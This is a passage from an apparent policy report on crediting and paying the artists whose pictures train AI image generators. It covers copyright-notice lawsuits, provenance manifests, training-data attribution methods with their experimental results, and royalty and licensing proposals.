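AI rules could use the same methods. Telling an artist whether one drawing was used reveals almost nothing to a competitor, whereas a full list would show where a company found its training material and how it chose it. If a dispute reached court, an expert could examine the register under a duty of confidence. Trade secrecy is therefore a good argument against publishing everything but quite a weak one against answering an artist's question, and it is weakest when the secret is that the company used a pirate library.

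### The name in the file

Many pictures online include their author's name in the caption, in the corner or in data stored inside the file. The software that prepares pictures for training usually crops and resizes them and keeps only the pixels and a caption, so the stored data is lost.

Removing copyright information from training images may be illegal in the United States. Section 1202 of the copyright statute, enacted in 1998, bars people from intentionally removing "copyright management information", such as the title, the author's name and the licence terms, if they know or have reason to know that the removal will enable or conceal an infringement. A court can award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation, so an illustrator with 1,000 pictures in a training set could receive between $2.5 million and $25 million. Article 7 of the EU's 2001 copyright directive has a similar rule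 but leaves the penalties to member states.

Many American lawsuits against AI companies include a section 1202 claim because of those sums, but most of these claims have gone badly for the plaintiffs. In November 2024 a New York judge dismissed the news site Raw Story's claim against OpenAI because the site hadn't shown that the missing names had done it any real harm. Another judge in the same court let a similar claim by The Intercept go ahead. Courts have also disagreed about whether the copy without the name has to be identical to the original. A California judge decided that it does, and in August 2024 dismissed the section 1202 claims of the illustrators suing Stability AI, but let their main copyright claims continue.

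The most serious setback came in a case that authors brought against Meta over the use of their books. In June 2025 the judge decided that, on the evidence in that case, Meta's training was fair use and so legal under American law. Because there was no infringement, removing the copyright notices couldn't have concealed one. On this reasoning, section 1202 protects an author's name only where the copying is already unlawful, so it isn't a right of attribution. It doesn't help an illustrator when training is legal and credit is all they could ask for, which is when a record of names would matter most.

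The rule has one practical advantage over a disclosure duty. Developers who kept the names that came with the pictures wouldn't have to spend thousands of working years trying to find them again.

### Why dealers have records

Article 9 was easy to introduce because it required hardly any new record-keeping. An auction house writes a catalogue entry for each lot, invoices the buyer and pays the seller. French dealers in second-hand goods, including art, have to keep a register that describes each object and identifies the person they got it from, so that the police can trace stolen property. Tax authorities want to see the accounts. When an artist asks about a sale, the dealer only has to look it up in records already kept for other reasons.

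Dealers also want to know who made a picture, because much of its price depends on the artist's name. The art trade handles works one at a time, and someone examines each closely.

A company that collects pictures from the web has none of these incentives. A generator trained on two billion pictures works just as well whether or not anyone knows who made them. Nobody looks at most of the pictures, and no buyer asks about them. Keeping a record can even hurt the company in a lawsuit, because the other side can demand to see it. Maurel cites the case that authors brought against Anthropic over pirated books, which Bodart told the committee had cost the company $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. The authors could work out which books were involved partly because pirate libraries have catalogues that list titles and authors. A crawl of the web has no such catalogue, and a developer that wants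 to avoid paying could conclude that it is safer not to make one.

For AI, a duty to give information therefore has to make people create the record, which it never had to do for art. Of the measures in the table, the French presumption does this most directly, by making a company that can't answer worse off than one that can. The British Parliament rejected a duty, the EU settled for a summary, and AB 2013 accepts a description that most developers could write from memory.

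A dealer's invoice is also enough to work out what the artist is owed, because the royalty is calculated from the sale price. But even a perfect register of training data would not show how much an illustrator's drawings had influenced a particular AI-generated picture.

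## How an image could be traced to its sources

How easily anyone can trace an image to its sources depends mostly on when they try. Noting a source while using it is simple, and logging training files is manageable. Working out afterwards which training pictures shaped a particular image is very hard, and the methods for doing it are still experimental.

### Signed provenance files

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for storing a picture's history inside its file. Software writes a packet of data called a manifest into the file's metadata. As Balan, Black and colleagues (2023) explain in *DECORAIT*, a manifest can state who made the picture, with what software, and how they edited it. It can also list the other files that went into the picture, called "ingredients". Each ingredient can have its own manifest, so a generated image's manifest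 could list the model that made it, and the model's manifest could list its training pictures.

Balan, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) built a small version of this chain in *EKILA*, a proposal for crediting and paying source artists. They put a manifest with the creator's name and a cryptocurrency address into each of 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits, then trained a GAN on them. Starting from a single generated digit, they could find the model, all 60,000 training pictures and everyone who should be credited. Obvious trained its model on a quarter as many pictures, so the same method could have worked for *Edmond de Belamy*. For much larger collections, one manifest can cover a whole archive of files.

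The chain has the same limit as any training-data disclosure, because it is identical for every image the model makes.

Whoever writes the manifest signs it with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature against a public certificate, which an authority issues only after verifying the signer's identity. If someone later changes the manifest, the signature no longer matches. But the signature doesn't prove that the contents are true. A developer could sign a list with half the painters missing and it would still pass these checks, though the signature would identify someone to hold responsible for the omission.

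Losing the manifest is a more common problem than forging it. The manifest is stored alongside the pixels, so a screenshot doesn't copy it, and Balan, Black and colleagues reported that social media platforms that don't support the standard remove it. These losses can happen without anyone intending them, even if the law forbids deliberately removing an author's name.

Someone can recover a lost manifest if a copy exists elsewhere. DECORAIT reduces each picture to a fingerprint of 256 numbers and uses it to look up the manifest in a shared registry. A second program then compares the picture with the possible match in more detail, because fingerprints alone produce too many false matches. An invisible watermark in the pixels can also point to the stored manifest. Both methods work only if someone registered or watermarked the picture before it lost its manifest, so they don't help with the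 billions of pictures already online.

### Images made from a supplied picture

Many generators let users upload a picture for the program to imitate or alter. The program has to open that picture, so it can record which file it used. When a program generates an image from text alone, it opens no pictures and has none to record.

Small custom models are almost as easy. The DreamBooth technique gives a general image generator extra training on a few pictures of one subject. In one example, EKILA uses nine pictures of one species of fish and then asks for a fish in a swimming pool. Those nine pictures are a complete list of what the customisation added. 5you's list of Kim Jung Gi's drawings would have been longer but just as easy to compile.

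A record of inputs shows that someone supplied a picture, but not that the picture affected the result. A user could upload an illustrator's drawing and get an image that shows no influence from it. In *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether input recordings affected the music a generator produced. Most of them work for Neutune, the company whose generator, MixAudio, they tested. MixAudio can make several instrumental parts of a track at once. For each part, one recording supplies the sound of the instrument. An optional second recording, shared by all the parts, supplies the harmony.

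The researchers replaced one recording, kept the other and generated the part again. They knew exactly what they had changed, so they didn't need to estimate anything. When they replaced the recording that supplied the sound, the part's similarity to the replacement rose from 0.63 to 0.89, and its similarity to the original fell from 0.92 to 0.64. On this scale, unrelated clips score 0.66 and a part scores 0.92 against its own source. Replacing the harmony recording changed the harmony but barely changed the sound. In a rival system, the harmony recording had hardly any effect, so crediting its composer would have been a mistake.

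Image companies could run the same test by swapping the reference picture while keeping the prompt and the random starting noise fixed, then checking whether the result changes.

The record still omits everything the underlying model learned earlier. Kim and colleagues therefore compared 994 generated parts with the training music. Their software flagged 59 as possible copies, and listeners judged only one to be a substantial copy of a track whose owners the record didn't name. This result is reassuring about copying in this system, which Neutune trained on licensed music, but the comparison didn't measure weaker influence.

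### Logs of training data

A log of training data can settle whether a developer used a picture. Without one, outsiders can try membership inference, a statistical test of whether a model was trained on a particular file. The test produces a probability. It can't measure how much the file mattered, as Brando (2025) notes in *Technological Aspects of Generative AI in the Context of Copyright*, a briefing for the European Parliament.

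Most of the methods below also require the log, because they compare an image with the pictures used in training. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) make this point about text models in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, and add that commercial services don't disclose their training data.

Even a complete log often lacks the artists' names, and a web address is a poor substitute. The Creative Commons brief *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026) points out that one page can contain an article by one person, comments by another and pictures by a third.

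A developer could also save copies of the model at intervals during training and use them to estimate how much each picture changed the model. TracIn, one of the methods covered in Creative Commons' July 2026 article *Attribution in the Age of AI*, uses this idea. But the developer has to decide to save the copies before training starts.

### Why one picture changes almost nothing

Researchers usually say that a training picture influenced an image if a model trained without that picture would have been less likely to produce the image. The most direct test is to retrain the model without the picture and compare the two models.

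Removing a single picture from a generator's training data almost always changes nothing noticeable. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) provide good evidence of this in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*. They used a generator trained on about 100,000 captioned photographs to make 110 test images. They then removed some of the photographs, retrained the model from scratch and measured its error on each test image, meaning how badly it handled that image in the task used for training. Removing 500 photographs at random raised the error by 3.51 thousandths, compared with 3.47 thousandths for removing 4,000 at random.

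Removing eight times as many photographs made no difference, so nearly all of the rise probably came from retraining, which starts from different random values and processes the photographs in a different order. These random differences would hide the effect of one randomly chosen photograph. One illustrator's drawing among two billion pictures would have a far smaller effect.

Overlap is another reason. A model that has learned what a fox looks like from 100,000 pictures of foxes can manage without any one of them. The pictures still matter together, because a model trained on none of them couldn't draw a fox, so it makes more sense to ask about an artist's whole portfolio than about one picture. The portfolio of an illustrator with a distinctive style might have a measurable effect on images made with that illustrator's name in the prompt.

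Retraining a large generator once for every artist is much too expensive, so researchers have developed several shortcuts.

### Similarity search

The cheapest shortcut is to look for training pictures that resemble the generated image. EKILA does this in stages:

1. It divides the generated image into 21 overlapping pieces: the whole image, its four quarters and its sixteen sixteenths. It does the same to every training picture.
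2. It converts each piece into a fingerprint and finds the training pieces with the closest fingerprints.
3. A second program compares each pair of pieces and gives them a score between 0 and 1.
4. It ignores scores below 0.7 and divides the credit for each piece in proportion to how far the remaining scores exceed 0.7.

Suppose a piece showing a cat's face matches two training pictures, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. These scores exceed the threshold by 0.2 and 0.1, so the first picture gets two-thirds of the credit for that piece and the second gets one-third. Each picture's total is the sum of its credit over all 21 pieces.

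Balan, Agarwal and colleagues tested EKILA on two image generators. One was trained on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned pictures from the web, and the other on 200 million stock images. They generated 40 images with the first and 60 with the second, then searched for matches among a random 10 million of the web pictures and a random million of the stock images. To decide which matches were correct, they asked Mechanical Turk workers whether each generated image and its match looked alike.

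When matching whole images, EKILA's top match was correct 83 per cent of the time for the web pictures and 71 per cent for the stock images. CLIP, a widely used program for comparing pictures by content, was correct 56 and 60 per cent of the time, respectively.

This shows that EKILA is good at finding pictures people consider similar, which is useful when a generator has copied something, but it doesn't show that those pictures influenced the output. The search also covered only one in 40 of the web pictures and one in 200 of the stock images, so the most influential pictures were probably not in it. The researchers acknowledge assuming that similarity is a good stand-in for influence, because retraining at this scale would be impractical.

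The assumption that an image resembles its sources can be wrong in two ways. A picture can resemble the work of an artist the model never learned from, as may be true of *Edmond de Belamy* and Glenn Brown. A model may also have learned how light falls on a dragon's scales from thousands of ordinary photographs that a search for dragons would miss.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate, without retraining the model, the effect of removing a picture from the training data. During training, each picture shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the model's error on that picture. This direction is the picture's gradient, a list with one number for each parameter. The generated image also has a gradient, and if the two point the same way, training on the picture probably made the generated image more likely.

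The estimate multiplies the two lists together, with a correction in between:

`influence ≈ g(generated image)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(training picture)`

The formula uses the inverse of H, a matrix, or table of numbers, that records how the parameters interact. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with a billion parameters it would have a billion billion entries and take up about a million terabytes at one byte each.

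Nobody can store that, so practical versions use approximations. TRAK, one of the best known, treats the model as linear, and D-TRAK adapts it to diffusion models. Even these versions have to store a lot of data. In the test on 100,000 photographs, D-TRAK used 30 gigabytes, more than the photographs themselves.

Brando objects that the mathematics requires strong assumptions that large models don't meet. The approximations can also fail badly. In one test with ten kinds of object, TRAK picked the most influential kind 11.8 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

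### Simulated unlearning

Another approach makes a trained model forget something and checks what changes. In one version, the researcher adjusts the model to raise its error on the generated image, while trying to preserve everything else it has learned, and then measures how much its error has risen on each training picture. The pictures with the largest increases count as the most influential, because the model seems to have relied on the same knowledge for them as for the generated image.

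Wang and colleagues compared this version with other methods on their 110 test images. They removed the 500 photographs that each method ranked highest, retrained from scratch and measured how much the error on the test image rose. A better method should cause a larger rise.

| How the 500 photographs were chosen | Rise in error (thousandths) | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.51 | None |
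| Comparing pixels | 3.59 | 0.6 seconds |
| Similarity search (DINO, an image-comparison program) | 4.76 | 0.01 seconds |
| Influence functions (D-TRAK) | 5.44 | 47 seconds |
| Simulated unlearning | 5.83 | 2.28 hours |
| Similarity search trained to imitate unlearning | 5.28 | 0.02 seconds |

Similarity search achieved a little over half the effect of simulated unlearning, measured from the random baseline. Resemblance is therefore a useful clue to an image's sources, but it misses much of what matters.

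Making the image took 21.5 seconds, and simulated unlearning took about 380 times as long. Image services charge roughly 5 to 10 cents per picture, so no company would run the method for every sale. The last method in the table is faster. Wang and colleagues ran the slow method on thousands of images and trained a similarity search to reproduce its rankings, which kept most of the accuracy. But the fast version learns only the order of the pictures, not whether the top one mattered ten times as much as the second or barely more, and a payment scheme would need that information.

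They also applied the fast version to Stable Diffusion, but couldn't check the results by retraining because of the cost. They could only check whether the fast version agreed with the slow method, and only for 100,000 candidates per image out of 400 million pictures.

### Forgetting a whole style

Simulated unlearning can also remove a group of pictures at once, which is closer to the question an artist would ask. In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), a team mostly from Sony AI, gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 extra training on pictures in 60 artistic styles, then made 16 copies of the model, each trained to forget one style. To make a copy forget Abstractionism, for example, they trained it to respond to descriptions of that style as though the prompt had described other styles. They then measured a style's influence on a generated image by comparing how well the full model and the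 copy that had forgotten the style account for that image.

This experiment has an unusually good standard of comparison. For each of the 16 styles, the researchers also repeated the extra training without that style. They could then see how often each method agreed with real retraining about which style had influenced an image most:

| Method | Agreement on the most influential style | Time for 320 images |
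|---|---|---|
| Forgetting one style at a time | 45.6% | 9 hours |
| Similarity search (CLIP) | 33.8% | Under a minute |
| Forgetting the generated image | 4.7% | 159 hours |
| Retraining without each style | The standard of comparison | 46 hours |

Random guessing among 16 styles would be right about 6 per cent of the time. The best method did far better but still named the wrong style for more than half of the images, so a company that gave all the credit to the top-ranked style would usually credit the wrong one.

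These conditions were also easier than those in a real dispute, because the styles were few, separate and labelled. Retraining removed a style only from the extra training, so Stable Diffusion kept anything it had learned about that style earlier. In a simpler test, on the ten kinds of object, the method agreed with retraining 72.7 per cent of the time, and similarity search did so 66.2 per cent of the time.

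Tracing an image by simulated unlearning works only as well as the unlearning itself. *No Encore* (2025), a study of music generators, found that existing unlearning methods didn't work well when applied directly to them, and made the models worse at the music they were supposed to retain.

### Dividing credit between two artists

Suppose that a generator learned from public-domain pictures and from two illustrators, Ines and Marek, who both draw woodland animals. Someone generates a fox in the snow. We can measure how well each possible version of the model accounts for that picture, and set the score of a model trained without either illustrator to zero. These figures are invented:

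| Illustrators in the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Ines only | 60 |
| Marek only | 50 |
| Both | 80 |

The two illustrators' separate scores add up to 110, but their joint score is only 80. The 30-point difference is the overlap, which the model could have learned from either of them.

The obvious method is to take out one illustrator at a time. Without Ines the score drops from 80 to 50, so she gets 30 points. Without Marek it drops to 60, so he gets 20. That accounts for only 50 of the 80 points, and nobody gets credit for the overlap.

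The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides up the whole score. It imagines the illustrators joining in every possible order, and averages what each one adds on arrival:

| Order | Ines adds | Marek adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ines, then Marek | 60 | 20 |
| Marek, then Ines | 30 | 50 |
| Average | 45 | 35 |

The two values add up to 80, with the overlap shared equally. Ines gets 56 per cent of the credit and Marek 44 per cent.

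The methods differ most when the two illustrators are nearly interchangeable. If the score would reach 80 with either one alone or with both, removing one changes nothing, so taking them out one at a time gives each zero. The Shapley value gives them 40 each, which is much fairer.

Contributors can also cheat easily. Suppose Marek uploads his portfolio again under a second name. Three interchangeable contributors now get 26.7 points each, and Marek collects two of the three shares. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), who propose the Shapley value as a basis for royalties in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, acknowledge this weakness. It would be a serious problem online, where the same picture often appears on many sites without any intent to cheat.

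### The test with four painters

Wang, Deng and colleagues tested their scheme on paintings by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt from WikiArt, the website from which Obvious took its portraits. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 extra training on different combinations of the four painters' work, of which there are 16, including none. They scored each model by the logarithm of the probability that it would produce a target picture, and averaged the results over 20 pictures.

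The painter whose style a picture imitated received the largest share of the credit. When the prompt asked for a mixture of Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso, the shares reflected that mixture.

This is encouraging, but the experiment had no independent measure of the correct shares. The researchers checked whether the shares matched what anyone would expect from the prompts, and the training captions had used the painters' names too. The starting model had also learned from a very large collection of web pictures, which almost certainly included famous works by all four painters, so the model "without Van Gogh" had probably still learned from some of his paintings.

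In a similar test, Wang and colleagues used logos from Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google, and then asked for a Coca-Cola logo. The four shares came out nearly equal, which the researchers regard as a sign that the method doesn't favour anyone unfairly. But shares always add up to 100 per cent, even if every contribution is close to zero, so four companies that had nothing to do with the logo would each get about a quarter of the credit. Anyone using the shares would first need to check whether the total contribution was big enough to divide.

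The number of combinations doubles with each added artist. Twenty artists would require more than a million models, and the two million who might supply a large generator's training data would require more than anyone could ever train. Researchers can approximate the answer, for example by sampling some of the combinations or doing part of the calculation during training. Wang and colleagues still expect their scheme to work best with a handful of owners who each supply a lot of data. They say a very small contributor's share would be tiny and possibly mostly noise.

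### Why the methods disagree

In the experiments above, the method of forgetting the generated image did well on the 110 test images but no better than guessing on the 16 styles. Both results could be right, since the first test measured the influence of individual photographs and the second measured the influence of whole styles. Adding up the scores of individual pictures doesn't reliably measure the influence of a group, because pictures in the same group overlap, as Ines and Marek do.

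Methods also differ in what they measure. Most estimate the change in the model's error on an image, but an artist cares whether the image would have looked different. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) warns that a change in one may not mean a change in the other. In the test on 100,000 photographs, simulated unlearning was best at finding photographs whose removal raised the error, while D-TRAK was slightly better at finding those whose removal changed the pixels of the regenerated image. An artist who lost a dispute under one method could reasonably ask for the other to be used.

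*ARIA* (2026), a set of diagnostic tests for music generators, describes a worse flaw in some methods, which rank the training music in almost the same order whatever the output. Kim and colleagues mention another study that found the same tracks near the top for different outputs. If such a method were used to credit artists, it would name the same few on every image. This flaw is easy to check for by running the method on images of a dragon and a tractor and seeing whether the same names come up.

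Retraining settles disagreements about an image's sources when the model is small. Nobody retrains a large commercial generator to check, so an artist and a company could each produce an expert with a different list of sources, and a court would have no good way to choose between them.

### Keeping the sources separate

Developers could avoid much of this by building the model differently. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) describe one such design in *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* They leave a general image generator unchanged and train a small, separate add-on for each source, such as an artist's portfolio, using only that source's pictures. When someone enters a prompt, a fixed rule sets each add-on's weight based only on the prompt, the partly generated image and the add-ons themselves.

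Taking out an artist then means leaving out one add-on. The result is identical to what the same procedure would have produced if the artist had never taken part, so nobody has to estimate anything or retrain the model. Someone could generate the fox with Ines, without her, and with neither illustrator, starting from the same random noise, and compare the images. The four scores in the Shapley example would also take little computation.

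Keeping the sources apart makes it harder to combine them well. The researchers tested prompts that needed two sources, such as an invented character drawn in a particular artist's style. Their best version used both sources in up to 64 per cent of images, compared with at most 26 per cent for earlier designs with the same guarantee.

The design doesn't work for existing models that learned from all their sources together. It also starts from a general generator that has already been trained, so the artists whose work is among that generator's two billion training pictures remain untraceable. It would suit a stock-photo agency or a studio that wants to add the work of a few hundred consenting artists to an existing generator and show what each contributed.

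### The Parliament's briefing and Creative Commons

In a July 2025 briefing for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, Brando, a computer scientist at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, describes a "traceability gap" between a generator's training data and its outputs. The gap has three causes. Training uses pictures in random batches, which makes the process hard to reverse. Each parameter reflects many pictures at once, and nothing in the system assigns credit to particular sources. Brando considers influence functions and similar techniques to be at the proof-of-concept stage, and says that no existing method gives a definitive answer about a particular copyrighted work. Payments would therefore have to be based on overall estimates rather than proof.

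In Creative Commons' article, published a year later, Jack Hardinges of that organisation and Irina Bejan of the non-profit OpenMined argue that AI systems can credit their sources "not perfectly, and not always, but enough and improving". Their reasons are that many systems now look up sources while answering, research on tracing influence is active, regulators are demanding more disclosure, and users expect to see sources.

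The two documents disagree less than their tone suggests. Brando also says the gap can be closed in principle, blames it on design choices and a lack of investment, and wants developers to do more about it. Hardinges and Bejan concede that estimates of training influence quickly become unreliable as models grow, and that different methods are likely to give different results. They also acknowledge that a link to a web page shows that the page supports an answer, not that it caused the answer.

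Their best argument concerns chatbots that retrieve web pages and cite them. The equivalent for images is a picture made from a supplied reference, which is a known source because the program opened it. For an ordinary image made from a text prompt, Brando's account is still more accurate. Later experiments have improved on the methods available in July 2025, but the best results come from work on small models, a few dozen styles, or systems built for tracing from the start.

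## Paying source artists

Some payments do not require tracing an image to its sources. The resale royalty requires only the price of a work and the name of the artist. Image generators often supply neither, so a royalty for source artists would have to adapt the resale right and find substitutes for both.

### What carries over

Collecting societies are the easiest part of the resale royalty system to reuse for AI-generated art. Two million artists can't each negotiate with and invoice every AI company. Societies such as ADAGP and DACS already have lists of artists and heirs and know how to pay them.

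The ban on waivers probably matters more for AI than for paintings. Illustrators reach the public through portfolio sites, social networks and agencies, and they accept each one's standard terms. If they could waive a payment for AI training, a waiver would soon appear in those terms.

It is harder to decide whether payment should replace consent. Painters cannot stop a collector from reselling a canvas, so the resale royalty gives them money they would not otherwise get. Copyright normally lets artists forbid copying, so an automatic payment for training would replace that right with a right to be paid. How much they would lose depends on the country. If the EU's exception for text and data mining covers generative AI, artists can forbid commercial training only by opting out. Where American judges treat training as fair use, artists already cannot forbid it.

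### Royalties on digital art tokens

Resale royalties on blockchain tokens have already gone from standard to optional. The token marketplace SuperRare, founded in 2018, gave creators 10 per cent of every resale, and other marketplaces copied it. In 2021 creators received more than $1.8 billion in royalties on $25 billion of sales, or about 7 per cent, according to Fordham IPLJ.

When the boom ended in 2022, marketplaces competed for traders by cutting fees. X2Y2 made the royalty optional, and LooksRare, Blur, SudoSwap and Magic Eden followed. OpenSea at first gave creators a tool to block resales on marketplaces that didn't enforce royalties, but later made royalties optional too. By early 2023 more than 80 per cent of trading took place on platforms that did not require royalties.

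That figure is good evidence that competition reduces voluntary royalties, since any marketplace that kept them became more expensive than its rivals. But it doesn't show how many buyers still chose to pay, and falling prices would have reduced creators' income anyway. AI companies also compete on price, so voluntary payments to source artists could face the same pressure.

The tokens also show that good records are not enough to get artists paid. A blockchain keeps a permanent list of sales, and software could pay the creator automatically, so nobody had to search for the artist or rely on a dealer's honesty. Creators still lost the money because no law required anyone to pay it.

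### What is missing

Generating a picture is not a resale. The file is new, and if the user later sells it, that is its first sale. Often the picture has no price of its own either, because many people use image generators for free or through a monthly subscription that also covers text and code.

One argument for the resale royalty is that a collector who resells a painting may have profited from the artist's growing reputation. An AI company has never owned the artist's work. It has only copied a file, and the artist still has the original.

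A payment for source artists therefore needs another justification. One of the two main arguments is that the company copied the work, which supports paying everyone whose pictures were in the training data. The other is that generated pictures compete with human ones, which supports paying working artists whether or not the company copied their work. Supporters often use both arguments, although each supports paying a different group of people.

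### The base and the share

In June 2025, the CSPLA, the French copyright council, received a two-part study of payment. In the economic part, *Remuneration for cultural content used by AI systems*, Farchy and Blain (2025) distinguish between the base on which a payment is calculated, the share that goes to culture, and the division of that share among artists.

Farchy and Blain argue that payments should be based on revenue from using models, because training earns nothing until someone sells the result. They would also count the revenue of companies that build products on other companies' models, which risks double counting. If an app earns €3 million and pays €1 million of it to the developer of its model, charging both companies on their full revenue would count that €1 million twice. Farchy and Blain want the French finance ministry to map these relationships between companies first.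 They also say a company can't claim to owe nothing because it chose to give a service away.

No formula has ever determined creators' share of revenue. French authors receive on average about 10 per cent of bookshop sales, and the streaming service Spotify keeps about 30 per cent of its revenue, but both figures reflect custom and bargaining power. A Swiss study tried to calculate what Google's search engine owed the press. It started with advertising revenue of 1 billion francs and attributed 55 per cent to searches relevant to news. An experiment suggested that 70 per cent of those users would not have used the service without press content. The study then gave publishers 40 per cent of what remained, or 154 million francs. Farchy and Blain call the method far from indisputable, and the 40 per cent is also a negotiated figure.

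One proposal would vary the share paid to source artists according to what an AI system is for. A basic rate would apply to a model that answers an insurer's customers, even if its training data included novels. The rate would be higher for a tool that identifies music, and highest for a generator whose illustrations compete with those of human illustrators. French music licensing already works similarly, since a hairdresser pays a much smaller percentage of revenue than a nightclub does.

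This rule is sensible for specialised products. It is harder to apply to a general chatbot that writes emails and also draws pictures, because most of its revenue has little to do with art. Its pictures may still do as much harm as those of a dedicated generator. The company would have to divide its subscription income by type of use.

Farchy and Blain reject charging companies according to the stage at which they use a work. Pictures are worth little in a training set of billions but much more when a company uses a few to specialise a model. A company could buy pictures at the low price and then use them for the more valuable purpose, and outsiders would rarely find out.

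### One revenue figure and two artists

In an invented example, a company earns €100 million a year from an image generator, an average of 10 cents for each of the billion pictures it makes. The company owes source artists 10 per cent of that, or €10 million, and administration costs nothing. It trained the generator on two billion pictures by two million artists.

Lotte is an obscure illustrator with 1,000 pictures in the training data, and nobody names her in prompts. Oskar is famous and has 10,000 pictures in the data, and users name him in five million prompts a year.

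Dividing the money equally among the two million artists would give each €5. A scheme can pay some artists much more only by paying others less or leaving them out.

### A payment for each output

The closest equivalent to a royalty is a payment each time the generator makes a picture. The company running the generator pays a share of the income from that picture, and the artists divide the payment according to how much each influenced the picture.

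Here the artists' share is one cent per picture. If the tracing method gives Oskar 40 per cent of the credit for pictures whose prompts name him, he receives 0.4 cents for each of five million pictures, or €20,000. Lotte's share of the training data would entitle her to about €5, but her influence on any one picture is so small that the method would probably record noise or nothing.

The French think tank Controv3rse (2025) proposed to the CSPLA that payments to artists be weighted by influence, and built an online simulator. Given a generated picture of a rose, the simulator searches ten million pictures in a public collection and divides a reward among the makers of the eight highest-scoring ones. This takes seconds, which shows that calculating such payments is feasible. But the score depends on resemblance, which is only a clue to influence, and the makers of pictures ranked below eighth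 get nothing.

More accurate methods are expensive. Farchy and Blain point out that if tracing a picture costs as much as the profit on it, nothing is left to share. They consider attribution unworkable for general models and more promising for specialised ones trained on a limited number of known works.

Tracing only a sample of the pictures would take less computing. The slow method that Wang and colleagues tested took 2.28 hours per image on a small model, so a billion pictures would take about 260,000 years of computing. A random sample of 100,000 would take 228,000 hours, which a large company could spread over many machines. About 500 pictures in the sample would come from prompts that name Oskar, enough for a fairly good estimate of what he is owed. An artist whom users name in only 1,000 prompts a year would appear in the sample about once in ten years. She would get €40 in that year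 and nothing in the others, instead of €4 every year.

Musicians have gone furthest towards payment based on outputs. GEMA proposes that AI companies pay both for training and for the later use of the music their systems generate. In the legal part of the CSPLA's *Task force report on remuneration for cultural content used by AI systems*, Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier (2025) compare the second payment to a *droit de suite* on synthetic content and warn that such a right could be very complicated to exercise. They think a fixed payment, perhaps based on the AI company's turnover, would often earn artists more.

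In 2025 STIM, the Swedish music society, launched a licence that lets AI companies train on its members' songs and relies on outside software to trace outputs back to those songs. The first licensee was Songfox, a start-up. This test is too small to show how much musicians, let alone illustrators, would earn from attribution. Illustrators also lack the music industry's registers of titles and owners.

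### A licence fee for training

Under a licence, the AI developer pays for permission to use a collection of works. The contract sets the base on which the payment is calculated, and the owner of the collection usually divides the money according to how many works each person supplied.

If everyone in the example joined one large licence, the €10 million would come to half a cent per picture. Lotte would receive €5 and Oskar €50. Oskar would do better to stay out and sell a separate licence for a model that imitates him.

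The stock-photo agency Shutterstock pays contributors in much this way. Farchy and Blain estimate, from only 58 people, that it has paid an average of $0.0078 per image every six months, and $46 per portfolio. At that rate Lotte's 1,000 pictures would earn $7.80 every six months. The two economists apply the per-image rate to all 615 million images in the collection and get about $4.8 million, or 2.2 per cent of revenue. The true share is probably nearer 1 per cent, because the payments cover six months and the revenue figure, $215.3 million, covers only three.

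Paying artists by the number of their pictures also ignores quality and use. A photographer with 200 dull pictures gets twice as much as one with 100 pictures that users constantly imitate.

Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier nevertheless prefer licences, because licences let artists refuse. They want artists to negotiate individual contracts, and those who can't or don't want to negotiate to be free to join a collecting society. A contract can also set a higher price for a sought-after work, and a different price for a charity than for a fashion house.

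Getting AI companies to sign deals is difficult. The study found that they usually refuse French rights holders who ask for payment. Some companies say they didn't use the works. Others offer to remove them from future training, or say they trained the model outside the EU. Most existing deals are with press publishers and cover the use of current news, not training. For instance, the French AI company Mistral signed a deal with the news agency AFP in January 2025 that excludes training on AFP's articles.

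Farchy and Blain also warn that separate deals favour whoever signs first. Once a developer has a contract with one well-known newspaper in a country, it has little reason to pay the others. The same would probably happen to illustrators. Farchy and Blain propose a voluntary marketplace where companies could get files, permission and a price together. This would make Lotte's pictures easier to buy but wouldn't create demand for them.

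Licence fees also go to whoever owns the copyright, whereas the resale royalty belongs to the artist even after a transfer of copyright. If an agency owned the rights in Lotte's pictures and passed on half the money, she would get €2.50. (The British research centre CREATe expects agencies and publishers to pass on at least half.)

There is some evidence that unpaid use discourages people from sharing new work. In 2020 the photo site Unsplash released 25,000 of its contributors' images for AI research and commercial use. Contributors whose pictures it included left at a higher rate than usual and uploaded much less, and professionals reacted more strongly than amateurs. These photographers had already agreed to let others use their pictures for free, so they were not objecting simply to the lack of payment, and a few dollars a year might not have persuaded them to stay.

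### A statutory right to payment

Under a statutory remuneration right, AI companies could use protected works without asking permission but would have to pay the authors, usually through collecting societies. Supporters disagree about when payment should be due.

Christophe Geiger, who had proposed a statutory remuneration right with Vincenzo Iaia, would have developers pay for the copying involved in training. In *Elaborating a Human Rights Friendly Copyright Framework For Generative AI* (2024), he argues that human rights law protects authors' moral and material interests, so commercial use of their works requires adequate payment unless there is a strong justification for not paying. In *Towards a statutory remuneration right for GenAI training for commercial purposes* (2025), he notes that outputs often copy no protected expression from earlier works, which is a good reason not to tie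 payment to copying in individual outputs.

The copyright scholar Martin Senftleben argues in *Win-Win* (2025) that EU rules requiring developers to respect opt-outs, disclose their training sources and pay in advance are likely to impede AI development. He would leave training free and make companies pay when they put a finished system on the market.

Senftleben's version has a practical advantage, because a company that trains its model in a country that requires no payment must still sell the finished product in Europe to earn money there. But artists would lose both their veto and the training records that might support a lawsuit.

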